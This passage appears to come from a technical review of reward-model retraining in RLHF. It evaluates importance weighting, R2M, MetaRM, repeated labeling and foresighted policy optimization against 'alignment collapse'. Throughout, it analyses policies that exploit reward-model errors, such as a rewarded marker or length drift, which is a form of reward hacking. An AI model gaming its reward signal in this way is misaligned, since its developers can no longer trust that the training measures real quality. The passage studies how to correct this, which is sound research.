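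The explanation for the gains is much less well supported than the gains themselves. Without the adjustment from $\alpha$, an exponent of 0.001 turns a log ratio of 100 into a weight of 1.1, instead of the exact weight of about $10^{43}$. With $\alpha=0.9$, no weight can exceed $10^{0.001}$, or 1.002, and a pair with a log ratio of $-100$ still gets a weight of 0.90. So the reward model is trained on nearly the same objective as it would be without the weights.

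If the weights caused the improvement, stronger weights should probably change the results systematically. Ackermann and colleagues tried exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 with $\alpha=1$, and two rounds gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. An exponent of 0.03 makes a substantial correction, giving a pair with a log ratio of $-100$ a weight of 0.05, but it didn't help more than an exponent of 0.001, which makes almost no correction.

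Another set of runs with Pythia 1B separates some of the method's other parts:

| Method | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with a new KL reference | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Changing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gives 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained by two rounds of the full method. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs. The gap to three rounds of the full method is larger, at 4.2 points, and may be a real benefit of retraining. As the length example showed, the original reward model can work for two rounds and fail later, so extending the run that changes only the KL reference would help show whether retraining explains the larger gap.

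Retraining could also help for a reason unrelated to covariate shift. If training converges in each round, two rounds with reward models $r_1$ and $r_2$ produce the policy

$$\pi_3\propto\pi_1\,e^{(r_1+r_2)/\beta}$$

This is the policy that a single round would produce with the average of the two reward models and half the KL coefficient. The method therefore works like a small ensemble. If retraining changes some of the reward model's errors, perhaps because the data are in a different order, averaging will reduce those errors even with equal weights. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging helped in this way.

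The formula also shows a drawback of moving the KL reference, since later rounds don't undo what the policy learned in earlier ones. If the first reward model overrates the marker and the second gives it no bonus, the policy still writes the marker in 84.5% of its responses after the second round. With the original reference, the share would return to 1% after the second round.

Ackermann and colleagues don't report a control run, in the paper or its appendix, that retrains the reward model with equal weights while changing the KL reference in the same way. Their clearest evidence for the theory comes from a small simulation with two-dimensional actions, exact weights and a reward model with only four hidden units. Ordinary training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, while three rounds with reweighting came close to the best possible result. This shows that the method can work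 with exact weights, but the simulation has no equal-weight control either.

### Learning from unlabeled responses

Reweighting reuses old responses. Other methods show the reward model the current policy's own responses but don't ask people to judge them.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) retrains the reward model on samples from the policy. One version uses the samples to learn better features of the policy's responses, and the other labels them automatically. Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the second version. For each prompt, the policy wrote ten responses, and a separate language model grouped those with the same meaning. Responses from the largest group were treated as better than responses from other groups. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, this method reached 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for PPO, though its results varied widely between runs. Using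 agreement between responses to judge quality is risky here, because a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model may make the same mistake in most of its responses.

MetaRM, a method from 2024, still trains the reward model on the old human labels, but uses unlabeled responses from the current policy to adjust the updates. It first takes a temporary training step that spreads out the reward model's scores for the new responses. It then calculates the gradient of the ordinary preference loss on the old pairs at these temporary parameters, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This is meant to find parameters that fit the old labels and still distinguish between new responses, which could help when a reward model gives all the new responses nearly the same score. But the method has no information about which new responses are better, so it could also spread their scores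 out in the wrong order.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the reward model access to the policy's internal state. Their method, R2M, works as follows in each training step:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and R2M saves the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers its last layer computes for each token.
2. A small attention module lets the reward model pick out information from these hidden states and combine it with its own features. The weight on the hidden states starts at zero and grows during training.
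3. The policy learns from the resulting scores.
4. R2M takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring response to each prompt, treats them as preferred and rejected, and updates the attention module and the final scoring layer. An extra loss term encourages larger differences among the scores. The rest of the reward model stays fixed.

Huang and colleagues added R2M to RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.9% to 24.8% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 28.4% to 34.5% for Llama-3-8B. On TL;DR, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy.

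The hidden states seem to matter. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise, the Llama policy's win rate fell to 25.4%, below that of ordinary RLOO. Updating only the scoring layer, without hidden states, gave 31.0% on the same benchmark and lowered the TL;DR win rate to 66.9%.

However, the labels in step 4 come from the reward model itself. If it rewards only S's marker, it will always label a marked response as preferred over an unmarked one, even though people would choose the marked one half the time. Each update will then raise the marker's bonus further. The hidden states may contain information about quality that reduces such mistakes, but step 4 provides no evidence of when people dislike something the reward model scores highly.

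The theory behind R2M has a similar gap. Huang and colleagues bound the average reward error by

$$\sqrt{1-\gamma}\;C+\Delta L$$

and the ordinary reward model's error by $C+\Delta L$. Here $\gamma$ measures how closely the combined features match ideal ones, $\Delta$ is how far the policy has moved from its starting distribution, and $C$ and $L$ are constants. The bound for R2M is lower whenever $\gamma$ is positive, but nothing guarantees that training on the reward model's own labels makes it so. The term that grows as the policy moves, $\Delta L$, is the same in both bounds.

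R2M's adaptive approach is also far from invariant. The same text produces different hidden states in different policy checkpoints, so its score can change during training even though its true reward doesn't. Like POLAR, R2M treats information about the policy as useful.

### New labels for current responses

The most direct remedy is to have people judge the policy's current responses. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers rarely run RLHF in a single pass in production, and they keep updating their preference data and reward models. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) cite Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 as an example of this periodic retraining.

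*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, uses an existing open reward model without retraining it to score all the policy's responses, and handles length with a separate penalty. The developers adapted the policy's training to the reward model's limits by choosing prompts partly to suit it, after finding that it couldn't consistently evaluate responses to a dataset of more complex instructions.

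A small number of new labels can reveal a common error. The marker-only reward model predicts that marked responses beat unmarked ones 65.2% of the time, but after reinforcement learning they actually win 50% of the time. About 50 comparisons between the new policy and W are enough for this difference to reach two standard errors. A developer who then trains only on new comparisons will find that the marker should get no bonus.

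Rare errors, like the earlier glitch, are harder to catch. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) try to find informative comparisons automatically. They train one policy to produce comparisons on which several preference models disagree, and an opposing policy to reduce the disagreement. On held-out data, this increased the share of comparisons that exceeded a disagreement threshold and also reversed the preference of the model standing in for human judgment. People could label such comparisons first. But the search can't find errors that all the preference models share, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging doesn't remove such errors either.

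### When the policy supplies its own training data

Repeated labeling creates a feedback loop. The policy determines which responses people label, those labels determine the next reward model, and that reward model determines the next policy.

The length example shows that this loop can fail even if every label is correct. Suppose developers lower the KL coefficient from 1 to 0.25, so each round changes the average length by 2,500 times the slope. A policy that averages 60 words then moves to 140. At that length, labelers correctly prefer shorter answers, so the refitted line slopes downward and the next round returns the policy to 60. The average alternates between 60 and 140 words forever, because training on each line moves the policy to a length where that line is no longer accurate.

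Gauthier and colleagues analyze the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first and a follower responds. The policy leads and the reward model follows, retrained on the policy's responses. They show that the full effect of changing the policy has two parts. One is the usual change in score under the present reward model. The other, which they call parameter steering, comes from the policy's influence on the next reward model. Together they amount to training the policy on the effective reward

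$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\big\langle \bar g,\ I(x,y)\big\rangle$$

where $I(x,y)$ is the change in the reward model's parameters from giving this response more weight in its training data, and $\bar g$ is the direction of parameter change that most increases the policy's average score. Standard iterative RLHF ignores the second term.

In a simple case, it is easy to see why including this term should help. Suppose that people rate single responses and that the reward model minimizes squared error on the policy's responses, with a freely adjustable constant in its score. Retraining sets this constant so that the average error is zero:

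$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{\text{retrained}}]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{\text{true}}]$$

A policy with the highest possible average score after retraining would therefore also have the highest possible average true reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the score before retraining, which doesn't guarantee this. The argument doesn't apply to pairs of responses from the same policy, because the constant cancels. Gauthier and colleagues' version for pairs avoids this problem by comparing each response with one from a fixed reference policy.

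They claim that without the steering term, the policy exploits the reward model's errors and the resulting data reinforce them, which they call alignment collapse. Honest labels on overrated responses should lower those responses' scores, so collapse is not inevitable. The danger is greatest when a limited reward model can't correct one error without creating another. In their simulation, the true reward had a single peak in a ten-dimensional space, and the reward model was a small neural network trained on only the 50 most recent responses. The standard method approached the peak and then drifted away, while their method converged to it. In further experiments, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger one substantially improved the standard method.

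Their correction, foresighted policy optimization, subtracts an estimate of how much retraining would lower a response's score. For single ratings, the approximate correction is proportional to

$$-\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{true}}(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla r(x,y)\|^2$$

with the gradient taken over the reward model's parameters. If a response scores 5 and deserves 2, a squared gradient norm of 1 and a coefficient of 1 reduce its effective reward to 2. In this case the correction simply replaces the learned reward with the true one, which a developer doesn't have. A more practical version estimates the error from how the score changed between the last two reward models.

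Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions over 500 rounds with Llama-3.2-1B as the policy. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses to a prompt and learned from the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. A frozen copy of the same language model supplied the preference labels. They then compared the resulting policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with another language model as the judge:

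| Comparison with standard iterative RLHF | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the labeling model's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction using successive reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first result is partly due to better information. This version used the labeling model to help choose among the eight responses, while the standard method used it only to train the reward model. Showing that steering matters would require a comparison with simply choosing the response the labeling model prefers. The second version had no such advantage, but its lead is small. The reported one-sided $p$-value is 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The comparisons also don't show whether the standard method caused collapse, meaning that it left the policy worse than at the start. The experiment trained only the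 final layer of a small reward model, so the results are weak evidence about larger systems.

### What each approach needs and can correct

The methods differ in the information they require and in the errors they can reach:

| Method | Information needed beyond the old labels | Errors it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional invariance | The name of the policy that wrote each response | Features whose link to preference differs between training policies |
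| Importance weighting | The probability of each response under its original policy and the current one | A poor fit to old responses that the current policy is also likely to write |
| R2M | The current policy's hidden states | Mistakes that those hidden states help to identify |
| Repeated labeling | Human judgments of current responses | Any error that appears often enough for labelers to encounter it |

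Importance weighting is harder to apply to mixed datasets than invariance is. PRISM records which responses came from GPT-4, but a developer outside OpenAI can't calculate the probability that GPT-4 would write them, which importance weighting requires. Ackermann and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave preference data from other policies to future work.

Like invariance, importance weighting can't correct an error that is absent from the old responses, because it just reweights pairs already in the dataset. Only new labels can address such errors, which is a strong reason to spend a limited budget on new labels first.

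An invariance penalty can still help alongside new labels when the old data greatly outnumber them. With nine comparisons between S and W for every one between W and the policy that learned to write the marker, training on both sets together lowers the marker's bonus only from 0.629 to 0.57. Training on the new comparisons alone would remove the bonus, but the reward model would lose everything else it could learn from the old ones. A strong enough penalty would remove the bonus and let the reward model keep the rest.

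Applying the penalty to the whole reward model would interfere with adaptation, though. In the length example, the right slope is positive below 100 words and negative above it, so a penalty across rounds would flatten the line again. A better combination would constrain only the features that developers suspect are signatures and refit the others in each round. The marker's weight would then have to be the same for every policy, but the weight on length could change as the policy's answers change.
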